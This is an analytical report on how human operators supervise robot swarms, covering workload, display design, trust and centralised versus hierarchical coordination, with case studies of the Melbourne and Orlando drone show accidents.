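Taranta and colleagues belonged to the other OFFSET team, which had one operator control 174 real robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This operator also had help from a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who dealt with the network and faulty robots, and an operations officer who led eight or nine field staff. Taranta and colleagues say these roles reflect how much responsibility one person could handle without becoming overloaded.

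### Does this mean workload is not the obstacle?

In OFFSET, one person supervised more than 100 robots. Concluding from this that workload is not what limits human control of swarms requires several premises, some much stronger than others.

The evidence for the number of robots is fairly strong, but mainly because of the 174 that Taranta and colleagues report. In the shift that Adams and colleagues describe most fully, the commander deployed 103 different robots. Only 91 real robots were available, so at least twelve must have been simulated. The 103 also includes every robot used over two hours, some of which may never have been active at the same time.

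In both teams, one person gave the commands. Supervision also includes deciding on the mission, looking after faulty robots and keeping people safe, and other people did much of this work. An operator and a dozen helpers are still far fewer people than 174 pilots, but it would be a mistake to plan a rescue service around one person working alone.

The inference also requires the commander's workload to have been acceptable. The 3.1 per cent figure supports this, but the measurements behind it were patchy. One commander judged vision, the one component that nobody measured, to be the largest contributor to their workload. The noise meter failed so often that most of its readings had to be filled in with random values around the average. Some errors may have made the job look harder, however. Adams and colleagues think stress raised the physical scores, which would have exaggerated the overload,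 and the commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the estimates.

Other operators and tasks might give different results. The operators were two developers with four years on the project, so their performance doesn't show how a firefighter would manage after a week's training. The task was also simpler than a real mission, because printed tags stood in for people, weapons and clues, and software could look up exactly what each tag meant. Adams and colleagues say that more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. The other team did mostly reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings.

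A commander whose workload is low for most of a mission can still be overloaded when something goes wrong. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose the robots. It might have launched real drones where the team wanted only simulated ones, which could have endangered the safety staff, so the commander had to pick robots one by one. At another point, the robots' reported positions were at least 30 seconds out of date, and the commander described "flying blind".

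OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can direct more than 100 robots through plays when the software works and colleagues handle much of the other work. Workload can still be the obstacle when the automation fails and the operator suddenly has to take over its tasks. New threats also added work. The same commander found the mission plans easy to run but said there was no real way to amend them during the mission, so the commander had to create new plays in response.

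### When robots join or drop out

The size of a swarm can change during a mission, as robots fail, leave to recharge or arrive as reinforcements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person watching. The 34 participants saw seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished during each clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

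In one study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the other, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with those from clips that showed the same number of drones as the clip before.

After small increases in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload as equal to or lower than in the comparison clips, and after small decreases they tended to rate it as equal or higher, so ten drones tended to feel easier after eight than after twelve. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after these small changes. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

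Hunt and colleagues suggest that mental effort lingers after a small decrease in the number of robots, while a large change makes people start afresh. They advise designers to add robots gradually where possible. A simpler explanation for the workload ratings may be that people who rate one short clip after another stay close to their previous answer. Hunt and colleagues also report no significance tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

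The drop in accuracy after large increases seems more relevant to operators, since it does not depend on how people rate themselves. It is also a reason to be careful about sending in many reinforcements at once. But the participants only watched, whereas a real operator would spend more time giving tasks and solving problems, and software could usually report a missing drone.

*From One to Many* (2024) found that people interacting with a swarm reported greater task difficulty and stronger emotional arousal when more of its robots were active. Deactivating some of the robots might therefore relieve an operator, but it would leave fewer robots at work.

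### Too little to do

A reliable swarm may give its operator too little to do more often than too much, and underload is harder to notice than overload. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They became less able to keep their attention on the task. The vehicles used decentralised scheduling, but a dependable central planner would presumably leave an operator just as bored.

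*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* reports that bored operators spent most of their time distracted, yet their performance did not necessarily suffer. They also tended to keep themselves much busier than the task required. This might be a sensible way to stay alert, or it might mean interfering with robots that were working properly.

Distraction is more dangerous in an emergency, because the operator has to work out what is happening before taking over. Cummings and Mitchell say that just noticing a problem can take from seconds to minutes. If the operator takes 40 seconds to notice and understand that a group of drones is heading the wrong way at 10 metres per second, the drones will have flown 400 metres before any correction. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) calls this the "out-of-the-loop"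 performance problem and attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust.

Using fan-out as a target has a drawback. Longer neglect times raise fan-out, but they also give the operator fewer reasons to look at each robot. The operator of a swarm with a very high calculated fan-out could therefore be badly prepared to take over.

OFFSET provides little evidence about underload because its commanders regularly issued plays and talked to colleagues, and most drones needed a new battery after 10 to 20 minutes. Someone watching a swarm patrol a quiet forest all night for signs of fire would have much less to do.

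### What depends on how the robots coordinate

Much of the operator's workload comes from the task and the interface. In any swarm, it would depend on how often robots break down, how many of their findings need human judgement, how many steps it takes to give an order and which kinds of robot are mixed together. When Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator supervising several kinds of vehicle, the effect of mixing them depended heavily on how busy the mixture kept the operator.

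The coordination type matters more for dividing up tasks. A central planner, squad leaders or an auction can all do this for the operator, who then needs to step in only when the result is wrong or the system fails. In a centralised swarm, one failure can force the operator to take over the whole job at once, or leave nobody able to do it. Taranta and colleagues admit that they could not have commanded the swarm at all if the program that ran their plays had failed. They planned to run the program on the robots instead. An auction should continue after losing one bidder, so the operator would not have to take over.

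An emergent swarm may need no explicit division of tasks, and a single command could be enough for any number of robots. However, an operator who finds the swarm hard to predict may have to check and correct it more often. The neglect time of the whole group would then be short, even if each robot hardly ever needed help.

None of these studies measures how large that effect is. Both OFFSET teams ran their plays through central software. Hunt and colleagues' drones flocked by reacting to their neighbours, but nobody had to control them. Verbruggen was right to list heavy workload among the problems common to swarms. To find out whether emergence adds to that workload, researchers would have to give operators the same task and interface and change only how the robots coordinate.

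## Knowing what the swarm is doing

An operator with time to spare can still misunderstand the swarm's behaviour. Some of the robots' data never reach the screen, some arrive after the robots have moved on, and some arrive on time but mean little to the operator. A better radio link helps with missing and late data, but it doesn't help the operator understand what several hundred moving dots are doing.

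### Data that never arrive

Suppose 500 robots each send a 100-byte report ten times a second, with their position, speed, battery level and a few sensor readings. Together they send 500,000 bytes, or 4 megabits, every second. They also need to send extra data to address their messages, check for errors and take turns on the radio. A home internet connection can easily carry 4 megabits a second, but a radio channel shared by 500 robots among the buildings of a flooded town may not be able to.

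Designers can shrink the reports that robots send. In the dissertation *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) considers 200 robots that each report only two coordinates, a heading and a speed. At 16 bits per number, one update from the whole swarm takes 12,800 bits, so ten updates a second would need 128 kilobits per second. Walker thinks even this would be far too much in places such as the deep ocean. Reports this short would also leave out problems such as a drone's camera fogging over.

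When a robot stops reporting, the display's designer has to decide what happens to its symbol. If the symbol stays at the last known position, a crashed drone looks like a hovering one. If it disappears, a drone that has flown behind a block of flats looks like a lost one. A symbol that fades as the last report ages would avoid both mistakes. Drones that fly low between buildings are more likely to lose contact and also more likely to hit something, so the display may be least reliable where the operator most needs it.

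Operators do not always need to see every robot. Walker describes an earlier experiment in which people steered 40 simulated robots in search of targets. One display showed every robot live, and another showed only the swarm's average position and an ellipse for its spread. A third updated one robot per second, so updating the whole swarm took at least 40 seconds. People found as many targets with the summary as with the full display, but significantly fewer with the single-robot updates. However, the summary display relied on the assumption that the robots had plenty of bandwidth among themselves to compute it.

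### Data that arrive late

If a drone flies at 10 metres a second, a report that is two seconds old shows it 20 metres from its true position. If all the drones fly the same way and their reports are equally old, the flock appears in the wrong place but keeps its shape. If the reports differ in age, the shape is wrong too. Two drones flying side by side can appear 20 metres apart, and the operator may think that the formation is breaking up. If the reports are two seconds old and an order takes another two seconds to arrive, the drones will be 40 metres beyond where the operator saw them when they receive it.

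In another experiment that Walker describes, the delay was 10 seconds in each direction. One display showed the reported positions and headings, and a second also showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept going straight. The forecast helped people find significantly more targets, though still fewer than people who had no delay.

That forecast ignored the robots' reactions to one another, which matter a great deal in a flock because one robot's turn makes its neighbours turn. If a central planner has assigned the paths, a computer can show where each robot should be now, and those positions are wrong only by how far the robots have strayed from the plan. But a planner does not prevent stale data. The OFFSET commander who described "flying blind" was directing a mostly centralised swarm.

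### Recognising a behaviour and guessing where it leads

People are surprisingly good at seeing what a group is doing. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested people on three behaviours: rendezvous, where robots gather at one point; flocking, where they settle on a common direction; and dispersion, where they spread out. According to Walker's dissertation, 72 people recruited online watched 20-second clips of 2,048 simulated robots. The share moving at random started at half for each behaviour and rose after every right answer.

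On average, people could still name the behaviour when about 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random, leaving only about 300 robots performing it. Rendezvous was the easiest to recognise. Flocking became easier to recognise the longer people watched, probably because the robots need time to align. Several participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the whole pattern.

This talent could lead an operator to overlook many faulty robots, because people can see a flock even when most of the robots are not in it. People were also worse at recognising clips where every robot moved at random than clips of any of the three behaviours. That comparison is a little unfair, because the easiest clips of each behaviour still had half the robots taking part. Even so, it suggests that people sometimes see order where there is none.

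Forecasting is harder. In Walker's second study, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew an outline on a touch screen to show where they expected the swarm to end up. They could redraw it as often as they liked. Each drawing's score was the overlap between the drawn and real outlines, divided by the total area the two covered.

The average score was 66 per cent for dispersion, 43 per cent for rendezvous and 40 per cent for flocking. If the two outlines were the same size, a score of 40 per cent would mean that each covered 57 per cent of the other. For drawings made in the first 15 seconds, when a forecast is most useful, the flocking score fell to 25 per cent. Dispersion may not be easier to forecast despite its higher score, because a slip of the finger matters less when the swarm covers a large area. Rendezvous was the easiest behaviour to recognise but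 still hard to forecast, so an operator who knows what a swarm is doing may not know where it will end up.

Some errors may be systematic. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that when people judged the centre of a motionless swarm, their answers shifted in the direction it seemed to be heading.

### Every robot or a summary

The forecasting study also compared four displays. One showed every robot, and another showed the swarm's centre point, an ellipse around the swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. The other two showed only selected robots, called leaders, either around the edge of the swarm or throughout it. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) reports that people forecast as accurately with the centre and ellipse display as with the full display, and less accurately with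 either leader display. In the dissertation, the scores were 51 per cent with the ellipse or full display and 46 to 47 per cent with the leader displays. Most people still preferred to see every robot.

A heat map is another kind of summary. It colours each square of the map by, for example, how many robots it contains or how thoroughly they have searched it. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

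| Display | Numbers sent per update for 256 robots | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot, with heading | 768 | The overall pattern, if symbols crowd together |
| Centre and two ellipses | 34 | Single robots, headings, and splits in the group |
| Leaders around the edge | Up to 16 | How the robots fill the middle |
| Leaders throughout the swarm | 2 per leader, up to 256 | The swarm's outer boundary |
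| Heat map | One per map square | Faulty robots and direction of travel |

A summary can mislead the operator as well as leave out detail. Walker put the centre point halfway between the outermost robots in each direction. If a flock 40 metres wide leaves one robot 100 metres behind, the marked centre jumps back 50 metres, where there may be no robots. The smaller ellipse would give the operator a clue, but only if they noticed it. A heat map of searched streets may likewise use the same colour for a street searched just now and one searched an hour ago, even though the water has risen since then.

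The best display depends on the task. In Walker's third study, 21 people steered 256 robots past obstacles to a goal. They were equally fast with the full display, the ellipses, and the leaders spread throughout the swarm, but slower with the leaders around the edge. When Walker paused the task and asked which way the swarm was heading, people answered most accurately with the full display. Operators could reasonably use a summary most of the time, if they can call up individual robots when something looks wrong.

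It is less clear how much an accurate picture improves results. In the steering study, people's accuracy in judging the swarm's position and heading accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how quickly they reached the goal. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) found a closer link in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*. Their 31 participants used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target and mark hazards that the robots could not detect. Twice during each five-minute task, the screen went blank and participants answered questions about where the robots were, what was happening and what would happen next.

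On their second attempt, people who answered more accurately also tended to get the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude. Knowing where things were and what would happen next mattered most. Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second attempt partly because it produced more significant correlations, and this choice may exaggerate the link. The cause could also run the other way, since robots already gathered near the target are easier to keep track of. Still, the difference between the studies makes some sense, because steering a flock to a visible goal requires little detailed knowledge, while keeping robots out of danger requires knowing where the robots and the dangers are.

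### Trusting a swarm for its looks

Operators who can't easily tell how well a swarm is working may judge it by its appearance. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that people tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics, such as how well the robots' headings lined up and how widely the robots had spread out, rather than on its performance.

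In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues then examined whether this depends on who steers. Twenty people supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. They steered the robots themselves, left the steering to a search program or shared it with the program. At least every 30 seconds, they rated their trust from -10 to +10. The average correlation between trust and performance was -0.08 when people steered, -0.01 when they shared the steering and 0.14 when the program steered. All three are close to zero, although the screen showed how many targets the swarm had found. Nam and colleagues suggest that people who only watched had more attention left for the swarm's performance.

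In the averages for the three conditions, higher trust seems to go with better results. People found 74 targets when they steered and gave an average trust rating of 5.1, whereas the program found 56 and earned a rating of 2.6. But people had no control when the program steered, and Nam and colleagues think they disliked being left out. The higher trust may therefore have come from being in control rather than from better results.

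Walker's fourth study, with 22 people and a similar search, agrees with the 2017 finding. The spread of the robots' headings accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in trust, while the number of targets found accounted for less than 5 per cent. Judging by appearance had some basis here, because robots that stayed together identified targets faster, and a flock with scattered headings may be about to split. But appearance can also mislead, because a tidy flock could be flying over streets it has already searched.

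More information did not correct this. One group in the same study also saw lines between robots that could communicate and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds. This group did not find significantly more targets than the group without them. It reported a higher workload and, in the surveys after each run, lower trust. Participants said the graph drew their attention away from the swarm, so Walker recommends putting extra information on the swarm itself. Because the group had both the lines and the graph, we cannot tell whether the lines alone would have helped.

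Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, studied which swarms people prefer, which is related to trust but distinct from it. Ninety people watched simulated teams of ten robots look for a target area and rated how friendly and how capable each team seemed. Their preferences were far more closely related to these ratings than to how long the team took. Robots that spent longer sharing the target's location seemed friendlier, and robots that kept further apart seemed more capable. The same people rated friendliness, capability and preference one after another, so the ratings would probably have agreed somewhat anyway. Still, a fire service that let its staff choose a swarm by watching it fly might not get the fastest one.

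### What specialists want explained

An operator who sees what a swarm is doing may still not know why. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 people with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics about drones that search for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in the other, it missed some of the casualties. The participants suggested explanations and listed questions they would ask to find the fault.

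Agreement among the robots came up most often, in 24 explanations and 18 questions. For example, the specialists wanted to know how many robots had detected a casualty and whether they disagreed. Path planning came next, in 22 explanations and 14 questions, followed by communication, hardware and the division of tasks. The design of the swarm came up least.

Operators need explanations because a stopped swarm that needs help can look the same on a map as one that doesn't. The specialists suggested that the drones in the stopped swarm might be recharging, avoiding an obstacle or waiting for slower members, and in all these cases the operator should probably leave them alone. If the drones have stopped because they have lost contact with each other, they may need help.

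Some specialists also asked why a task went to one group of robots rather than another, or what would happen if the two groups swapped. A central planner can compute the answer by comparing its plan with the alternative. In a consensus swarm, the robots' bids or votes may explain the choice, if someone collects them. An emergent swarm has no group decision to look up, so software would have to reconstruct the cause from what each robot sensed and did.

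The specialists saw problems with explanations too. Reading one in an emergency can delay the operator's response, and a larger swarm produces more of them. Naiseh and colleagues cite a study by Mualla and colleagues in which people preferred filtered explanations to receiving one from every robot. Explanations can also go out of date. One specialist thought it might be better to hide those that no longer match the swarm's state, but that would leave the operator with no explanation whenever the link is poor. Showing each explanation's age seems better.

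These wishes come from specialists, who may want more technical detail than a firefighter would. A newer approach lets operators talk to the robots through language models. In *SwarmChat*, Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025) describe an interface that turns a few words into an order and receives status reports from each robot. They tried it with sample commands and left large user studies for later. Confirming that a robot has carried out an order is also much easier than explaining why forty drones have stopped.

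### Who holds a picture of the whole group

A central planner already has information about the group, because the robots report to it. Showing that information to the operator takes at most one more communication link. The information may be wrong, for instance if the planner still lists a crashed drone as searching its street. The operator may also not look at the relevant part, as happened with a wind reading at a drone show in Melbourne.

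A decentralised swarm may have no overall picture of what its robots are doing, because they can coordinate without one. Designers then have to build one just for the operator. The few outdoor demonstrations that Verbruggen knew of in 2019 made this easier by assuming good communications and using external equipment to track the robots. Their operators may have had a better picture than they would get on a real mission.

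In the simplest method, every robot reports to the operator, and other robots relay reports from those out of range. If each report from 500 robots needs five transmissions on average, every update takes 2,500 transmissions instead of 500. Radio traffic rises from 4 megabits a second to 20, and the robots nearest the operator have to relay most of the reports.

Robots can send fewer messages by combining their data as they relay it, so that each robot needs to send only one short message. To calculate the swarm's average position, each robot adds its own coordinates to the totals it has received and passes on the new totals, along with a count of the robots included. But if a robot near the operator's end of the chain fails, all the robots behind it drop out of the average, and the operator may not notice unless the screen also shows the count.

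Walker's leaders offer another way to collect data. In one version, a robot becomes a leader if its timer runs out while none of its neighbours is a leader. Most robots are then one link away from a leader, which can gather their data for the operator. The leaders don't need to plan anything, so the swarm can remain decentralised.

In some decentralised swarms, each robot may still have information about the whole group, as the Perdix drones would have if they really shared all their data. The operator then needs contact with only one drone, but sharing all the data among all the drones also takes many messages.

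In Walker's fourth study, operators also had an emergency command to reunite a scattered flock. The interface collected every robot's position, calculated the centre of the swarm and sent that location back to the robots. Walker concedes that the command breaks with the distributed nature of a swarm, and it works only if the interface can reach all the robots. An operator who wants a complete and current picture of a decentralised swarm therefore needs much the same reliable links as a central planner, links that many designers hoped to avoid needing.

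## Centralised and hierarchical swarms

A central planner gives the operator a picture of the whole group and a plan that lists every robot's task or path. Before launch, software can simulate the plan and find problems, such as two drones whose paths pass too close together. To make a change, the operator edits one plan instead of instructing hundreds of robots.

In return, the operator depends on a plan that suits the conditions, software that shows what matters, and a radio link. If each drone carries its part of a finished plan, as in the two light shows described below, the fleet can fly without a link, but nobody can then correct it. If a computer plans during the mission, robots that lose the link get no new tasks.

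### The Melbourne drone show

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. Nobody was hurt. The fullest account is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The investigators had a recording of the ground computer's screen and of the crew's conversation.

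Each drone carried a list of timed waypoints, which are positions to reach at set moments, and flew through its list independently. The drones had no sensors for avoiding collisions. They stayed apart only by keeping to their waypoints, which placed neighbours as little as 1.5 metres apart. The software reported a drone as out of position once it was 0.8 metres from its target, but two neighbours that each drifted that far towards the other would already have collided.

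That afternoon, the mast of a moored boat stood in the way, so the pilot in command, who was the swarm's operator, raised the route to the show area by 11 metres, shifted it 2 metres sideways and lifted the whole show by 8 metres. Because the show was centrally planned, the pilot could change the paths of all 500 drones with a few settings, then check the result in a virtual preview. But the pilot had never moved a show before and needed a colleague's help by phone, which took up 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. The change also put the top of the show at 126 metres, above the permitted 120.

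The preview could find conflicts between flight paths, but the danger that evening was the wind. The drones could handle winds of up to 8 metres a second. The crew's last reading, 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres a second at ground level, and the pilot pointed out that the wind would probably be stronger higher up. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to test the wind with a single drone, but the pilot did not know this. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new chief executive were waiting. The pilot launched the show after answering "terrified" to the final checklist item, which was about the pilot's confidence.

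| Time | What happened | Ability that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 18:17 | The crew takes its last wind reading, on the ground | Predicting: nobody knows the wind at the height of the show |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch; within about 20 seconds the screen shows wind of 9.9 metres a second, with no alarm | Observing: neither pilot knows that the screen shows the wind |
| 18:31:11 | With 123 drones reported out of position, the swarm leaves for the show area automatically | Changing: nobody interrupts the programme |
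| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position but has not selected any drones | Stopping: the order goes to no drone |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone | Stopping: most cannot hold position in the wind |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground computer loses connection to almost 400 drones | Observing, changing and stopping |

The wind readout was new in the latest version of the software, and the company had not formally trained its pilots on that version. Both pilots said they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading. They did see the wind's effects, since the copilot counted more than 50 position errors within half a minute of the launch order. But according to the drones' documentation, such errors only needed monitoring unless they kept growing, and neither pilot connected them with the wind.

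In the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell stressed that pilots should know everything their ground software can do. The bureau also recommended an alarm, but did not count the lack of one as a cause of the accident. It reasoned that an alarm would have had to draw attention to both the readout and the excessive wind, and that nobody could tell whether it would have. This seems too cautious, because a warning that read "wind above limit" would have made sense even to a pilot who had never noticed the readout.

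The pilots had about half a minute between the readout passing the limit and the swarm's departure. The programme moved to its next phase automatically, so the swarm would continue unless they intervened. Stopping it over the launch site would also have been risky, because the pilot had already warned people nearby that drones might fall on them. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

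By the time the drones received the order to hold position, the wind had risen to about 18.5 metres a second, more than twice the limit, and stopping was much harder. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the motors could not produce enough lift to hold the drones in place, so they sank into the harbour. Most still appeared on the screen as holding position when the connection dropped. The analysis relied on the ground computer's records and on logs from drones that had stayed out of the water, so the evidence about those that sank is less direct. Recalling the whole swarm at once would probably have caused more collisions, and landing it would have put the drones in the harbour. The pilot could only recall drones individually, and only those still connected.

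Wind this strong would also have pushed a decentralised swarm off course if its drones had the same motors. The lack of collision sensors is more closely related to central planning, because a precise timetable lets designers leave them out. But a central plan does not require leaving them out. With extra equipment, which would have added weight, the same drones could have followed the plan and still swerved to avoid one another.

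### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, a drone from a show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he needed open-heart surgery. A weather station two nautical miles away recorded a wind of only 3 metres a second, and the problem this time was that the drones had the wrong plan.

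According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the network, restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. All the others showed green, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The layers of drones rose unevenly, and drones collided as they moved into their first picture.

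The company also found that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, too close to the audience. A rotation that small is easy to miss on a map, but it moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. Someone had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The safety board published its conclusions in September 2026. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the board blamed configuration errors and poor oversight, and that someone had entered the wrong centre point in the show software.

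The crew's prediction was wrong before the drones took off, because the fleet carried out a different plan from the one they expected. They also missed the error when observing the drones, since a green light evidently did not mean that a drone had the right flight paths. Crews can check for this, as in Melbourne, where the pilot had confirmed that all 500 drones had received the show.

After the collisions, the pilot decided it was safest to let the remaining drones finish, because of the steps needed to pause the show and recover them. They landed without further incident. The decision may well have been right, but it means the operator had a way to stop the swarm and thought it too dangerous to use.

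Other kinds of swarm can also receive wrong inputs. An emergent swarm given a boundary in the wrong place could have flown too close to the audience too. Central planning makes it easy for one wrong number to move every drone, but it also gives the crew one place to look for the mistake.

### When the planner fails

The ground computer kept working throughout the Melbourne accident, and nothing in the accounts of Orlando suggests that a computer failed there. A swarm that needs its planner during the mission has another weakness, because the planner is a single point of failure.

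The German Aerospace Center's central architecture, proposed by Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, is designed to remove this weakness. Backup command computers take over automatically, and a mesh network, in which messages can travel by several routes, keeps the robots in contact. The planner can also delegate decisions to others.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude that central control with these additions will "outperform alternatives across all metrics", but their own ratings do not support this. They rate centralised swarms as medium for fault tolerance and robust communication, even with backups and a mesh network, and decentralised swarms as high for both. They rate centralised swarms higher on efficiency, predictability, adaptability and working with people. These ratings are qualitative judgements based on other studies, not measurements.

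A backup computer helps less if the same problem can disable both computers. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission and the failures are independent, both will fail in 1 mission in 10,000. But if a tenth of each computer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a software fault, both will fail in about 1 mission in 900. A backup also does not help if the plan itself is wrong. In Orlando, the crew's preparations included making sure that the software matched on all the show computers, so a second computer might have held the same wrong settings.

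### Layers of leaders

A hierarchy spreads the planning over many machines. If ten top leaders each direct ten squad leaders, and each squad leader directs ten robots, the swarm has 1,110 robots in all. If a squad leader fails, its ten robots stop getting orders. If a top leader fails, its ten squad leaders and their hundred robots stop getting orders from above. The squad leaders may still be able to finish the work they have, but they will not receive any changes to the plan.

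This is much better than losing all 1,110 robots, but smaller losses become more common. Suppose a single planner and each leader in the hierarchy have the same 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission. If the single planner fails, the whole swarm loses its orders, so the average loss is about 11 robots per mission. In the hierarchy, the average loss is about 21, because most robots depend on two leaders. The whole swarm would lose its orders only if all ten top leaders failed. However, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the 110 leaders fails, so the operator should expect to deal with a missing leader on most missions.

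If reports reach the operator only through the leaders, then when a top leader fails, 111 robots also disappear from the screen at once. The operator cannot immediately tell whether one robot has crashed or all 111.

Every layer also delays orders going down and reports going up. If each leader takes one second to plan for the robots below it, an order that passes through two layers arrives at least two seconds late. If each leader sends a summary every two seconds, a robot's report that passes through two layers may be up to four seconds old when it reaches the operator.

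A hierarchy can send orders faster than a single planner. If each message takes 10 milliseconds to send, a planner needs about 11 seconds to send separate orders to 1,110 robots. In the hierarchy, each leader sends ten messages, which takes a tenth of a second. This saves time only if leaders can transmit simultaneously without interfering with one another, and most of the saving is lost if they all have to share one radio channel.

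Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that squad leaders may speed up the swarm's immediate reactions, but that orders take longer to pass down as the group grows. One expert they interviewed thought hierarchies work particularly well in small groups. The calculation above suggests that radio capacity matters as well as size. A large hierarchy could still be quicker than a single planner if its squads are far enough apart to use the same channel.

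### Does the operator know who leads?

In succession, another robot takes over from a failed leader. This keeps the group working, but the operator may not know which robot is now in charge. If the operator sends an order to the old leader and gets no reply, they may wrongly conclude that the whole squad is lost.

Succession by tail number is easier for the operator to follow than succession by altitude. An operator who knows which robots are working can tell in advance which has the lowest number, but cannot be sure which will be flying highest when the leader fails. With succession by altitude, two robots at nearly the same height, each with slightly outdated data about the other, could also both take over as leader.

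The robots may also replace a leader that has not failed, because they can detect only that it has gone silent, perhaps after flying behind a building. If they replace it after one second, the old leader may reappear and resume giving orders alongside its successor. Waiting ten seconds makes this less likely but may leave the robots without new orders for that long. Designers can reduce the risk of conflicting orders by numbering each change of leader, so that robots ignore orders from previous leaders. But a robot that has not heard about the change will keep obeying the old leader.

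A robot that takes over as squad leader needs the operator's latest decisions. Suppose the operator closes a street because of a gas leak, and the squad leader fails ten seconds later. If the successor last copied the plan a minute ago, it may send a robot back into that street. The operator's screen should therefore show which robot leads each squad and which version of the plan it has. Alternatively, software could find the current leader and resend the recent orders. The operator would then have less to remember but would depend on the software to do this correctly.

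### HECTOR, a hierarchy built for supervision

*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy designed around the needs of one operator. A planner breaks the operator's missions into tasks and forms teams to carry them out. Each team's leader passes on assignments and collects reports. While the robots are working, the operator can add or cancel missions, change their deadlines or priorities, or assign particular robots to them. The screen shows a map, the order of the tasks, and a timeline for each team and robot.

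The main test simulated 80 robots of three types, which made deliveries, searched areas and caught moving targets. They completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 smaller jobs, in about three minutes. The planner revised its plan 12 times and never took longer than 0.87 seconds. The operator once gave one task priority but also asked to send ten robots to another, which would have left too few for the first. The software reported the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two orders. This shows how a planner can help, because the operator learned about the problem before the robots acted on it.

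Dividing the robots into teams also made planning faster, so a hierarchy can be useful even if no leader ever fails. In a comparison with 30 tasks, HECTOR took less than half a second on average to make a plan and finished the work in 184 seconds. A method that planned for all the robots at once took 90 seconds per plan and finished in 328 seconds.

However, HECTOR plans only six tasks ahead. When Wang and colleagues let it plan for every known task, computing one plan took 416 seconds, more than twice as long as the whole mission took with the shorter plans. Unlike the crew of a light show, the operator can see what the teams will do next but cannot read the whole mission in advance.

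HECTOR also does not interrupt a task already under way when the plan changes. Wang and colleagues chose this rule for safety and continuity, and it makes sense for a robot carrying something heavy. But if the operator cancels a search because of a gas leak, robots that have already started it may carry on. None of the four requests orders robots to stop immediately, so a fire service would need a separate stop command.

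The 80 robots formed 49 teams in those three minutes, or about one every four seconds. No operator could keep track of so many leaders. HECTOR makes this largely unnecessary, because the operator makes requests by naming missions or robots, and the software works out which teams each request affects.

Wang and colleagues also simulated fleets of up to 170 robots, with a 5 or 10 per cent probability of failure. The robots still completed every task, though the largest fleet took 1,120 seconds at the higher failure rate and 923 at the lower. The fleet of 120 finished sooner at the higher rate, which suggests that chance affected the times. These results are encouraging about the loss of ordinary robots, but Wang and colleagues did not separately test the loss of a leader or the planner. All the tests were simulations, including a more realistic one with 12 drones, and the researchers did not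 measure the operator's workload.

### How predictable is a centralised swarm?

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate predictability as high because, they argue, engineers can make the planner's decisions deterministic, or at least "reproducible under given inputs". Their argument concerns the plan, but an operator wants to know what the robots will do.

The Melbourne drones had exact waypoints and could measure their positions to within centimetres, yet many were out of place before they left the launch area. The plan was no use for predicting what 500 drones would do in wind they could not resist. In Orlando, the wind was light, but predictions based on the intended flight paths would still have been wrong.

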